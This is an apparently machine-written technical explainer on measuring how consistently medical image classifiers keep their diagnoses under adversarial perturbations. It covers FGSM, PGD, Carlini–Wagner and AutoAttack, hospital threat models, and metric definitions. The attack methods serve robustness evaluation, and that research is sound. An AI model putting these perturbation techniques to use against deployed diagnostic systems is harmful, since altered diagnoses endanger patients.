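# Per-class consistency of diagnoses under adversarial perturbation in medical classifiers

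## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the basic counts

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a retinal photograph, and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations. A computer has tuned the constants in these operations, called parameters, on thousands of images with known diagnoses. Each diagnosis on the list is a class, and a case belongs to the class of its true diagnosis.

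Researchers have known since 2013 that a change to an image too small for anyone to notice can change a neural network's answer. A small change computed for that purpose is called an adversarial perturbation. Per-class consistency is the share of cases in a class whose diagnosis stays the same after the perturbation, whether or not it is correct, so it measures something different from accuracy. For example, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines accuracy as the share of images that get their true label and the "fooling ratio" as the share whose label changes.

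### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such numbers per pixel, so at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the network receives 150,528 numbers. Layer by layer, it converts them into one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them affect the diagnosis, so adding 10 to every logit would not change it.

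Take a chest X-ray classifier with three classes: no finding, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and mass. Suppose that for one image the logits are 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one. Writing z for a logit and p for a probability, the formula for class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)),

where K is the number of classes. Here it gives about 0.59 for no finding, 0.36 for pneumothorax and 0.05 for mass. The diagnosis is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit as well. "Probability" is a slightly generous word for these numbers. Nothing in the formula guarantees that 59 of 100 such patients are in fact healthy, and networks under attack often attach very high probabilities to wrong diagnoses.

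The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, in this case 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. A perturbation has to close that gap to change the diagnosis. How much the image must change depends on both the margin and how steeply the logits respond to the pixels, so a small margin alone doesn't mean that a small change is enough.

Softmax assumes that exactly one diagnosis applies. A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so some classifiers give a separate yes or no for each one.

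### Counting right and wrong diagnoses

A confusion matrix is a table of true diagnoses against the classifier's diagnoses. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 unaltered chest X-rays.

| True diagnosis | Classified as no finding | Classified as pneumothorax | Classified as mass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 740 | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Pneumothorax | 24 | 120 | 6 | 150 |
| Mass | 16 | 4 | 30 | 50 |
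| Total | 780 | 144 | 76 | 1,000 |

The correct diagnoses lie on the diagonal. Overall accuracy is their sum over all cases: (740 + 120 + 30) / 1,000, or 89.0%.

Recall is calculated one row at a time. The classifier finds 30 of the 50 patients who have a mass, so recall for that class is 60.0%. Recall is 80.0% for pneumothorax (120 / 150) and 92.5% for no finding (740 / 800). A class's recall is called its clean accuracy when measured on unaltered images and its robust accuracy when measured on perturbed images.

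Precision is computed down a column of the confusion matrix instead of across a row. The classifier returns "mass" 76 times and is right 30 times, a precision of 39.5%, although it finds 60.0% of the masses. Of the 46 false alarms, 40 come from the healthy group, which is so large that mislabeling just 5% of it as masses produces that many. Precision is 83.3% for pneumothorax and 94.9% for no finding.

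Many medical papers report balanced accuracy, the unweighted mean of the per-class recalls, in which a class of 50 patients counts as much as a class of 800. Here balanced accuracy is 77.5%, well below the overall accuracy of 89.0%.

### Computing a perturbation

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. If the X-ray above is healthy, its loss is −ln 0.59, or about 0.53. If that probability fell to 0.20, the loss would rise to about 1.61.

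An attacker turns training around. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

Here x is the original image, y its true class, δ the perturbation and ε the budget, the largest change allowed to any one pixel value. The constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is called an L-infinity bound. It limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change, so an attacker normally changes nearly all of them. This attack is untargeted, which means it succeeds with any wrong diagnosis. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong diagnosis, which is harder to get.

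Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, does so in one step. The attacker computes the gradient, a list that gives for each pixel value how fast the loss would rise or fall if that value went up a little. Then every value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

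x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

If the gradient at three pixel values is 0.03, −0.2 and 0.0001, the changes are +ε, −ε and +ε. Only the signs count.

Goodfellow's explanation for why such small changes matter is that networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny effects add up (recounted in Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*). Suppose, for illustration, that taking any single value from black to white would move the margin by only 0.001. Shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 of that range, each in the harmful direction, would then move the margin by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. That is more than the margin of 0.5 in the example, so the diagnosis changes.

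Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It usually starts from a random point within the budget, takes a short step of size α along the sign of the gradient, computes a new gradient at the new image, and goes on:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_t) ).

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Dong and colleagues, for example, take 20 steps of 1/255 each with budgets of at most 8/255, so without the projection a pixel could move far outside the budget. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss where FGSM overshoots.

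The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) replaces the loss with the margin, defined as the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and drives it below zero. AutoAttack, from Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein (2020), runs several different attacks that need no hand-tuning and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Even if they all fail, an adversarial perturbation may still exist.

### Budgets and pixel scales

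Programmers often divide pixel values by 255 before feeding them to a network, so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of one grey level is ε = 1 on the 0–255 scale and ε = 1/255, about 0.004, on the 0–1 scale. Papers usually write the fraction, and 4/255 usually means four grey levels. Some programmers instead rescale to a range from −1 to 1, where one grey level is 2/255. If a paper does this without saying which scale its budget refers to, the reader can't tell whether 4/255 means four grey levels or two.

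*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses perturbations of 4/255 on medical images and describes 8/255 as common for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small natural photographs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) calls 2/255 near-imperceptible and 32/255 clearly visible.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's parameters. An attack that uses these parameters is called a white-box attack. Such an attack is plausible in a hospital. *Secure yet fragile* (2026) considers a network of hospitals that train a shared model together and each keep a copy on their own machines, so anyone who breaks into one imaging workstation also gets the parameters and gradients.

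In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output probabilities, and needs many such queries to work out which changes help. A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker computes perturbations on a substitute network and uses them on the real one, where they often work because different networks tend to share weaknesses. Dong and colleagues call this the "no-box" setting. They also list a grey-box setting, where the attacker has full access while training a program that generates perturbations but needs none afterwards.

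In their tests on dermoscopy images (magnified photographs of the skin), the damage depended heavily on the attacker's access to the model. A three-class model had an overall accuracy of 60.0% on unaltered images. At a budget of 1/255, white-box PGD reduced this to 8.9% and a query-based black-box attack reduced it to 19.3%. PGD perturbations transferred from another network reduced it only to 58.5%.

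### An early medical result and its later tests

By 2019 several groups had shown that medical classifiers could be fooled. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) asked how small a perturbation would be enough. They trained ResNet-50, a large network originally designed for natural photographs, on three two-class tasks: diabetic retinopathy serious enough for referral against the rest in fundus images (photographs of the back of the eye), pneumothorax against no finding in chest X-rays, and malignant against benign in dermoscopy. They then ran white-box, untargeted attacks on the trained networks.

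With perturbations limited to 1/255, PGD cut overall accuracy from 91.0% to 0.0% on the fundus images, from 94.0% to 0.0% on the chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on the skin images. FGSM, which takes a single step, cut it to 1.2% on fundus, 1.9% on X-rays and 30.0% on skin. Ma and colleagues rescaled their pixels to the range from −1 to 1 and do not state which scale the limit refers to, so 1/255 may mean one grey level or only half of one, but the models are fragile in either case.

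They concluded that medical images are easier to attack than natural ones, which often require perturbations larger than 8/255. This comparison is weaker than it appears from the raw numbers, because the figure for natural images comes from targeted attacks, while their own attacks were untargeted and therefore easier.

Their second finding concerns the number of classes. Ma and colleagues added mass as a third chest X-ray class and nodule as a fourth, keeping only images with a single label. At 1/255 there was almost nothing left to compare, since most of the attacks had already reduced every model to zero. The difference appears at 0.3/255, in overall accuracy:

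| Number of classes | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.99% | 16.26% | 0.56% | 0.49% |
| 3 | 90.01% | 10.07% | 0.30% | 1.84% |
| 4 | 84.26% | 3.01% | 0.08% | 0.17% |

Under FGSM, the two-class model keeps about 17% of its original accuracy and the four-class model under 4%, so the four-class model's lower starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the gap. The order is the same under PGD, but the differences are fractions of a percentage point. Under CW the order changes, and the three-class model does best. We can't tell from these overall figures whether the extra loss fell on the new classes or the old ones.

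Later work has mostly confirmed this fragility. Mouton and colleagues trained standard networks on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes CT, X-ray, ultrasound and tissue slides. AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced balanced accuracy to about 0% on all five. Balanced accuracy can only be zero if the recall of every class is zero, so in this case the average also shows what happened to each class. The experiment doesn't test the claim about 1/255, though, because the budget was larger and the images were only 32 pixels wide.

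The results of Dong and colleagues are closer to a direct check. With AutoAttack at 1/255, overall accuracy on skin images fell from 64.9% to 36.9% for a two-class model and from 60.0% to 8.5% for a three-class model. On fundus images, it fell from 71.3% to 12.8% with two classes and from 50.0% to 6.7% with four. Accuracy under attack was again lower with more classes, at least against a white-box attacker. But the two-class skin model kept more than half of its original accuracy at 1/255, and a larger perturbation of 8/255 was needed to reduce its accuracy to 1.6%.

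Dong and colleagues found transfer attacks harder to carry out against multi-class models, perhaps because the boundaries between many classes differ more from one network to the next. With transferred PGD perturbations at 8/255, the two-class skin model had 21.2% overall accuracy and the three-class model had 38.5%. I would not rely heavily on this difference, because with transferred CW perturbations at the same budget the two models were almost level, at 20.5% and 19.3%.

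The choice of network may matter more than either the kind of image or the number of classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that most of the fragility came from using networks far too large for the task, which have very steep loss surfaces. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared networks of different sizes that did about equally well on unaltered images. On chest X-rays, PGD at ε = 1 cut the overall accuracy of ResNet-50 from 96.9% to 0.8%, but that of a five-layer network only from 96.4% to 88.4%. (The unit of ε is presumably the grey level on the 0–255 scale, since their budgets run up to 10.) They attacked with FGSM and PGD only, and a stronger attack might well reduce the small network's accuracy further. Still, a gap of almost 88 points between two networks on the same task is hard to reconcile with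 the idea that medical images are inherently fragile.

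## What per-class consistency is and how to compute it

Rodriguez and colleagues' five-layer network lost eight points of overall accuracy under attack, but this net figure doesn't show how many patients got a different diagnosis. Perhaps 8% of patients lost a correct diagnosis, or perhaps 11% lost one and 3% gained one. The network may also have switched some patients from one wrong diagnosis to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Counting all these changes requires comparing each patient's diagnosis on the unaltered image with the one on the perturbed image, separately for each disease.

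### Following 100 patients

In this invented example, 100 patients all have a mass, and a classifier labels each X-ray as no finding, pneumothorax or mass. On the unaltered X-rays, the classifier finds the mass in 80 patients. After the perturbation, 60 of those 80 still get the right diagnosis. Of the 20 patients it initially misdiagnosed, 12 keep the same wrong diagnosis, 6 get the other wrong one and 2 get the right one.

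| Measure for this class | Patients who count | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (A) | 80 of 100 right on the unaltered image | 80% |
| Robust accuracy (R) | 60 + 2 of 100 right on the perturbed image | 62% |
| Retention (V) | 60 of the 80 who were right stay right | 75% |
| Per-class consistency (C) | 60 + 12 of 100 keep their diagnosis | 72% |
| Flip rate (1 − C) | 20 + 6 + 2 of 100 change diagnosis | 28% |

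Two more shares connect these measures. Both are computed only over the clean errors, the patients whom the classifier misdiagnosed on the unaltered image. Let g be the share of clean errors that are diagnosed correctly after the perturbation, here 2 / 20 or 10%, and s the share that keep the same wrong diagnosis, here 12 / 20 or 60%. The remaining 30% get a different wrong diagnosis.

A patient who is right after the perturbation was either right before it or wrong before it. Patients who were right both times make up A·V of the class, and those who went from wrong to right make up (1 − A)·g. So

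R = A·V + (1 − A)·g.

A patient who keeps the same diagnosis has either kept the right one, which again gives A·V, or kept a wrong one:

C = A·V + (1 − A)·s.

With the numbers above, R = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.62 and C = 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.72. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

C − R = (1 − A)·(s − g),

so the whole difference between consistency and robust accuracy comes from the clean errors. If the classifier gets every unaltered image of a class right, then C, R and V are the same number. The difference grows for diseases that the classifier often misses. With A = 40% and the same V, g and s, R would be 36% and C would be 66%.

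R compares the perturbed diagnosis with the truth, while C compares it with the classifier's own diagnosis of the clean image. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found both comparisons used in the literature to define "adversarial example". They call a mismatch with the clean diagnosis a "prediction change" and a mismatch with the true class of the original image a "corrupted instance". A third definition, the "error region", uses the true class of the perturbed image. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets this definition aside because perturbed images usually have no labels. All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every unaltered image and the perturbation never changes the truth. The first condition fails in practice for nearly every medical classifier. The second seems safe for a change of a grey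 level or two, since the patient still has the mass.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) uses "consistent" in a different sense. There, an attack is consistent if it changes the classifier's answer but not the true class. Such an attack could reduce per-class consistency to zero.

### The transition table

All of the measures come from one table of counts, with the clean diagnosis in the rows and the perturbed diagnosis in the columns. For the 100 patients with a mass it could look like this:

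| Clean diagnosis | Perturbed: mass | Perturbed: no finding | Perturbed: pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 60 | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| No finding | 1 | 10 | 3 | 14 |
| Pneumothorax | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 62 | 28 | 10 | 100 |

The diagonal counts the 72 patients (60 + 10 + 2) whose diagnosis stays the same under attack. The "Total" column is the mass row of the confusion matrix on unaltered images, and the "Total" row is the mass row of the confusion matrix under attack. A paper that prints both confusion matrices therefore reports this table's totals but not the individual cells.

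The individual counts matter to a hospital. Of the 20 patients who lose a correct diagnosis because of the perturbation, 15 get "no finding" and may be sent home, while 5 get "pneumothorax" and will at least see a doctor. Of the 28 patients with "no finding" after the attack, 10 had the same result before it, so the attack did them no additional harm.

Each true class needs its own K × K table of counts, where K is the number of classes. That makes 27 counts for three classes and 729 for nine. Most of them will be close to zero in a decent classifier.

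*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the table to two rows and two columns, right and wrong, to compare language models before and after quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. For the mass class, this smaller table would show 60 patients diagnosed correctly both times, 20 who went from right to wrong, 2 who went from wrong to right, and 18 diagnosed wrongly both times. Those 18 include 12 who kept the same wrong diagnosis and 6 who moved to a different wrong one. Counting everyone who was right twice or wrong twice gives an agreement of 78%, six points above the consistency of 72%. With only two possible diagnoses, the two measures are equal because there is only one way to be wrong.

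Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, also count agreement as right twice or wrong twice, whatever the wrong answer was. They compared networks with each other and with people on natural images, and wanted to know whether two observers fail on the same pictures. Since two accurate observers agree often by luck alone, they corrected for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

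κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the mass class, chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38, or 57.2%, and κ is about 0.49. κ is a poor substitute for C because the chance figure assumes two independent observers, while here one network classifies two nearly identical images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) also points out that κ can never be high when the two accuracies are far apart, so an attack that lowers R forces κ down too. With A = 80% and R = 62%, κ cannot exceed 0.58 even if every image misclassified when clean is still misclassified under attack.

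### Why g is zero in the worst case

In the example, two patients went from a wrong diagnosis to the right one. This can happen when each patient has a single perturbed image, because an attack may overshoot or correct the diagnosis by chance. Most benchmarks define robust accuracy in a way that rules this out.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers on natural images, defines robust accuracy as the share of images that the classifier gets right for every perturbation within the budget. A change of zero is always within the budget, so an image that the classifier gets wrong unaltered counts as a failure even if the classifier gets every altered version right. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states explicitly that the network has to give the correct class for the original image and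 for all images around it.

So g = 0, and the formula for robust accuracy reduces to

R = A·V,

where V now means the share of correctly diagnosed patients who stay correct under every allowed perturbation. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, have the same result in terms of errors, for classifiers with two classes. They split the robust error into the natural error, which is the error on unaltered inputs, plus a boundary error from inputs that are right but close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. In the notation used here that is 1 − R = (1 − A) + A·(1 − V), which rearranges to R = A·V.

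For the 100 patients, counting the unaltered image as one of the tests lowers R from 62% to 60%, because two patients were diagnosed correctly only on the perturbed images. Consistency stays at 72%. Under the worst-case definition, C can't be lower than R, because every patient diagnosed correctly under all perturbations has also kept the same diagnosis. C also can't be higher than R + (1 − A), which it reaches when every wrong diagnosis on an unaltered image stays the same under all perturbations.

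Published clean and robust accuracies are enough to calculate retention and bound overall consistency. The top network in the CIFAR-10 table that Croce and colleagues published had an overall clean accuracy of 92.23% on natural photographs and a robust accuracy of 66.58% at a budget of 8/255. Its retention was therefore 66.58 / 92.23, or 72.2%, and its overall consistency was between 66.58% and 74.35%. This range is narrow because the network makes few clean errors. For a medical class with a clean accuracy of 50%, the range would be 50 points wide.

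All these figures are upper bounds in practice, because a better attack may succeed on some of the images that withstood the earlier ones. For the network just mentioned, one additional attack reduced robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%. Measured consistency is an upper bound for the same reason.

### What two accuracies leave open

Most papers publish A and R and nothing else about individual patients. Without the worst-case definition, the range of possible consistencies becomes much wider.

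With A = 80% and R = 62%, C can be as high as 82% or as low as 42%, and the example's true value of 72% is one of many that fit. Consistency is highest if the 62 patients diagnosed correctly after the attack were all diagnosed correctly before it, and all 20 clean errors keep their wrong diagnosis. It is lowest if all 20 clean errors become correct, because then only 42 of the 62 patients diagnosed correctly after the attack were also diagnosed correctly before it, and everyone else's diagnosis has changed.

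The general rule takes a little more notation. For one true class, let p_j be the share of patients with diagnosis j before the perturbation and q_j the share with diagnosis j after it. Let n_jj be the share with diagnosis j both times, so that C is the sum of n_jj over all diagnoses. A patient can only have j both times if they have it before and have it after, so n_jj is at most the smaller of p_j and q_j. In the other direction, a share of 1 − p_j do not have j before and a share of 1 − q_j do not have it after. Even if these are entirely different patients, they add up to 2 − p_j − q_j, and everyone else has j both times. So n_jj is at least p_j + q_j − 1. This can be positive for only one diagnosis, because all the p's and q's together add up to 2. Therefore

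max(0, max_j (p_j + q_j − 1)) ≤ C ≤ Σ_j min(p_j, q_j),

and it is always possible to fill in a transition table that reaches either end.

In the transition table above, the shares are 80%, 14% and 6% before the attack and 62%, 28% and 10% after it. The upper bound on consistency is 62 + 14 + 6 = 82% and the lower bound is 80 + 62 − 100 = 42%, the same range as from A and R alone. The full confusion-matrix rows from before and after the attack sometimes give a tighter range. If "no finding" had dropped to 8% after the attack and pneumothorax had risen to 30%, some patients initially classified as "no finding" must have changed diagnosis, and the upper bound would fall to 62 + 8 + 6 = 76%.

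Two papers give versions of these bounds for two outcomes, right and wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the ceiling on agreement, which is one minus the difference between the two accuracies. Rababah and colleagues prove a floor and a ceiling for the share of cases that are right both times, which is A·V here. By their bounds, a model that scores 60% both before and after a change could have answered anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions right both times. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the answers haven't changed.

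Publishing retention helps a good deal. If a paper gives A, R and V for the mass class, then 60 patients are right both times, the other two correct diagnoses must have come from clean errors, and 18 patients remain wrong:

| What a paper publishes for the class | Possible values of C |
|---|---|
| A and R | 42% to 82% |
| A, R and V | 60% to 78% |
| The transition table | 72% |

A paper's wording can obscure the difference between R and C. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested networks on PathMNIST, a set of bowel tissue images with nine classes. They used random changes, such as blur and brightness, rather than adversarial ones. Their formula counts how often the diagnosis equals the true class, but they describe the result as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". One network, ResNet-18, had an overall accuracy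 of 90.68% on clean images and a robustness figure of 62.84% under one of the brightness changes. If that figure is the share of all images diagnosed correctly, as in the formula, overall consistency could be anywhere from 53.5% to 72.2%. If it is the share of diagnoses that remain unchanged, consistency is 62.84% and the robust accuracy is unknown.

### Choices that make two figures incomparable

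Two papers can run the same attack on the same classifier and still report different numbers for the same disease, partly because they may group patients differently. Per-class consistency here groups patients by true class, but a paper can just as easily group them by their diagnosis on the unaltered image. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented X-rays, the classifier found 30 of 50 masses and raised 46 false alarms. Suppose that after a perturbation it still diagnoses "mass" for 15 of the 30 true masses and 4 of the 46 false alarms, and that 14 of the 20 missed masses keep their wrong diagnosis. Grouped by true class, consistency for mass is (15 + 14) / 50, or 58%. Grouped by clean diagnosis, it is (15 + 4) / 76, or 25%. A radiologist who sees "mass" on the screen without knowing the true class may well care more about the 25%. A paper needs to state which grouping it uses, because the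 two figures measure different things.

The treatment of clean errors causes more confusion, mostly because papers define "attack success rate" differently. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compute it only among cases the classifier got right before the attack, which gives 1 − V, or 25% for the 100 patients with a mass. Curl and colleagues, working on medical images, define it as the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong after perturbation, which is 1 − R, or 38%. The "fooling ratio" of Xu and colleagues is the share of images whose label changes, which is 1 − C, or 28%. All three rates can be computed from the same transition table.

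Under Curl and colleagues' definition, a classifier that misdiagnoses half of its patients has an attack success rate of about 50% before anyone attacks it. This matters for their results because they took networks trained on natural photographs and tested them on medical images without further training on those images. They report white-box success rates of at least 99.5% for vision transformers on all four datasets. How much of that is due to the attack depends on how many images the networks classified correctly before it.

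Leaving out the clean errors has its own drawback. Suppose a second classifier recognises only 50 of the 100 masses, the obvious ones, and keeps 45 of them under attack. Its retention is 90%, against 75% for the classifier that found 80 and kept 60, yet it helps 15 fewer patients. The group of correctly diagnosed cases changes with every classifier, so a comparison of V needs A beside it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, avoid this by dividing by all test images, in their case X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound frames. But their figure pools all the classes as well, so a reader can't recover R for any one disease. (What averaging over classes does to a result is a separate problem.)

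The same choice affects confusion matrices. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) draws the matrix for attacked CIFAR-10 photographs twice, once from successful attacks only and once from all predictions. In the first, the diagonal is empty, so the matrix does not show each class's robust accuracy. C cannot be computed from either version because neither records the clean diagnosis.

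A less visible problem arises when the attack skips the clean errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality* attacks only the cases the model classified correctly, which makes sense for R because the others have already failed. But if someone later computes consistency from the saved images, every clean error will count as having kept its diagnosis, because its image was never altered. For the 100 patients, this would give (60 + 20) / 100, or 80%, instead of 72%.

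Consistency also depends on whether a diagnosis must survive one perturbation or several. Suppose three attacks each change the diagnosis of 20 patients out of 100, so consistency is 80% under each attack. If the attacks affect the same 20 patients, 80% of diagnoses survive all three. If they affect entirely different patients, only 40% do. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its attacks succeeds. An average over perturbations would be 80% in both cases. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) computes such an average, label stability, over six mild image changes.

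When chest X-rays can show several findings, researchers must choose whether to measure consistency for each finding or for the whole image. CheXpert, one of the datasets that Curl and colleagues used, has 14 labels, and an image can carry more than one. Suppose the yes-or-no answer for each of the 14 findings stays the same in 98% of images. If all the changes fall in the same images, 98% of images keep their complete list of findings. If no image has more than one change, only 72% do, and if the changes are independent, about 75% do. A paper that counts an image as changed when any answer changes can therefore report much lower consistency than one that counts each answer separately.

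Only the separate count gives a figure for each disease. For each finding, the class consists of the images in which that finding is truly present, and one image can belong to several classes. The answer is yes or no, so a clean error that doesn't stay wrong must become right. Then s = 1 − g, and consistency follows from the other three measures:

C = 1 − A − R + 2·A·V.

It also depends on the probability threshold above which the classifier predicts a positive. Changing the threshold changes both A and C, so it has to be the same for the clean and the perturbed images.

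### Measuring it step by step

1. **Fix the classifier and the test images.** Count the images in each true class. Run the unaltered images through the classifier twice and check that all diagnoses agree. Some defences add random noise inside the network, and Croce and colleagues exclude such classifiers from their ranking partly because the same input can get different answers on different runs. For these, some of the flip rate would have nothing to do with the perturbation.

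2. **Save the clean diagnosis of every image**, next to its true class. Decide in advance how to treat ties between two classes. Kalita and Singh count it as a flip when another class draws level with the original diagnosis.

3. **Decide what the attack pushes away from.** The usual attack raises the loss for the true class. On a clean error this makes the true class even less likely, and it has no reason to dislodge the wrong diagnosis that is already there, so errors can look more stable than they are. To find the lowest consistency that an attacker could cause, compute the loss for the clean diagnosis instead. For correctly diagnosed patients the two attacks are identical. For clean errors, the second one may produce a correct diagnosis, which counts as a flip. Worst-case robust accuracy is then still A·V, with those accidental successes left out.

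4. **Perturb every image, including the clean errors.**

5. **Check the perturbed images.** Every pixel value must lie within the budget and within the valid range, for instance 0 to 1, and the image must actually have changed. Kalita and Singh found that one of their six changes, a rotation by two degrees, left every image in OCTMNIST (retinal scans, 28 pixels wide) exactly as it was. At that size no pixel moves by half its own width in either direction, so rounding to the nearest pixel puts it back. The measured flip rate was 0.0%, which could pass for perfect stability. Saving files can have the same effect: a perturbation of less than half a grey level, such as the 0.3/255 in Ma and colleagues' tests, disappears if someone stores the image as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

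6. **Run the classifier on the perturbed images** with the same settings, and save each diagnosis next to the clean one. With several perturbations, save a diagnosis for each, because nobody can reconstruct from separate percentages how many patients survived all of them.

7. **Fill in one transition table for each true class.** Read off A, V, g and s, then compute R and C from the formulas and also by direct counting. If the results differ, there is a mistake in the table. The row totals must match the confusion matrix on unaltered images.

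8. **Report the counts along with the percentages**, and give the attack, the budget and the pixel scale. Small classes make these figures very uncertain. For 72 patients out of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) runs from about 63% to 80%. The share of clean errors that keep their label rests on just 20 patients in the example, and its interval runs from 39% to 78%.

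## Why a stable diagnosis can still be wrong

A classifier that answers "no finding" for every X-ray has a per-class consistency of 100% for every class under any perturbation, but it misses every pneumothorax and every mass. Consistency measures whether a diagnosis stays the same after a perturbation, not whether it is correct, so it can be very high while accuracy is very low. A wrong diagnosis that the perturbation doesn't change is a stable error.

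Kalita and Singh tested whether the stability of a diagnosis helps predict its correctness beyond what the classifier's confidence provides. Their 201 evaluations covered three sets of natural images and one medical set, the retinal scans of OCTMNIST.

### Four measures

The Decision Consistency Framework applies six mild, non-adversarial changes to each image: a 2-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint random noise (a standard deviation of 0.01 on the 0–1 pixel scale), a slight blur, and JPEG compression.

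Label stability is the share of the six mild changes under which an image keeps its original diagnosis. Its average over the images in a class measures that class's consistency across these changes. Confidence is the highest softmax probability, and confidence deviation is the average amount by which it moves, up or down.

Take the X-ray from the first section, classified as "no finding" with a confidence of 0.59. Suppose five changes leave the diagnosis alone, with confidences of 0.57, 0.61, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.58, while the blur turns it into pneumothorax at 0.52. Label stability is 5/6, or 0.83. Confidence deviation is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.07) / 6, or 0.028. The consistency score combines the two with equal weight:

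consistency score = ½ · label stability + ½ · (1 − confidence deviation),

which gives 0.90 here. Confidence deviation has an odd property. If the blur had produced pneumothorax at 0.59, the deviation for that change would have been zero despite the new diagnosis.

The consistency-accuracy gap is a model's overall accuracy minus its mean consistency score, so a model with 63% accuracy and a mean score of 0.93 has a gap of −0.30. Mean scores were above 0.91 for all 28 of the main combinations of network and dataset, so the gap largely reflects the error rate. Kalita and Singh use it only as a reason to examine recall for each class.

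### Why a flip requires a small margin

Let z be the logits of the clean image, z′ those of the changed image, and Δ = z′ − z the shift. The clean diagnosis is a, the class that overtakes it is b, and the margin γ is the gap between the two highest logits in z. Since b's logit is at most the second highest in z, z_a − z_b ≥ γ.

A flip means that b has caught up with a after the change:

z_b + Δ_b ≥ z_a + Δ_a, and therefore Δ_b − Δ_a ≥ z_a − z_b ≥ γ.

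Between them, the two logits have to close the whole gap. The remaining step compares this with the length of the entire shift, ‖Δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all the logits. For any two numbers u and v, (u − v)² can't exceed 2(u² + v²), because the difference between the two is (u + v)², which is never negative. With u = Δ_b and v = Δ_a,

(Δ_b − Δ_a)² ≤ 2(Δ_a² + Δ_b²) ≤ 2‖Δ‖².

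Taking square roots gives γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The X-ray above has a margin of 0.5, so its diagnosis can't change unless the logits shift by at least 0.5 / √2, or about 0.35. A shift of that length is enough if "no finding" falls by 0.25 and pneumothorax rises by 0.25, because both logits are then 1.75 and a tie counts as a flip.

The proof doesn't depend on the network or on how the image changed, so the inequality also holds for adversarial perturbations. An attacker gets a much larger shift from a small change in the pixels.

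### Why stability mostly repeats confidence

Whether a perturbation flips a diagnosis depends on the logit margin and on how the perturbation shifts the logits. Because the margin is already known from the clean image, stability can give further evidence about correctness only if perturbations shift the logits of wrongly diagnosed images differently from those of correctly diagnosed images with the same clean logits.

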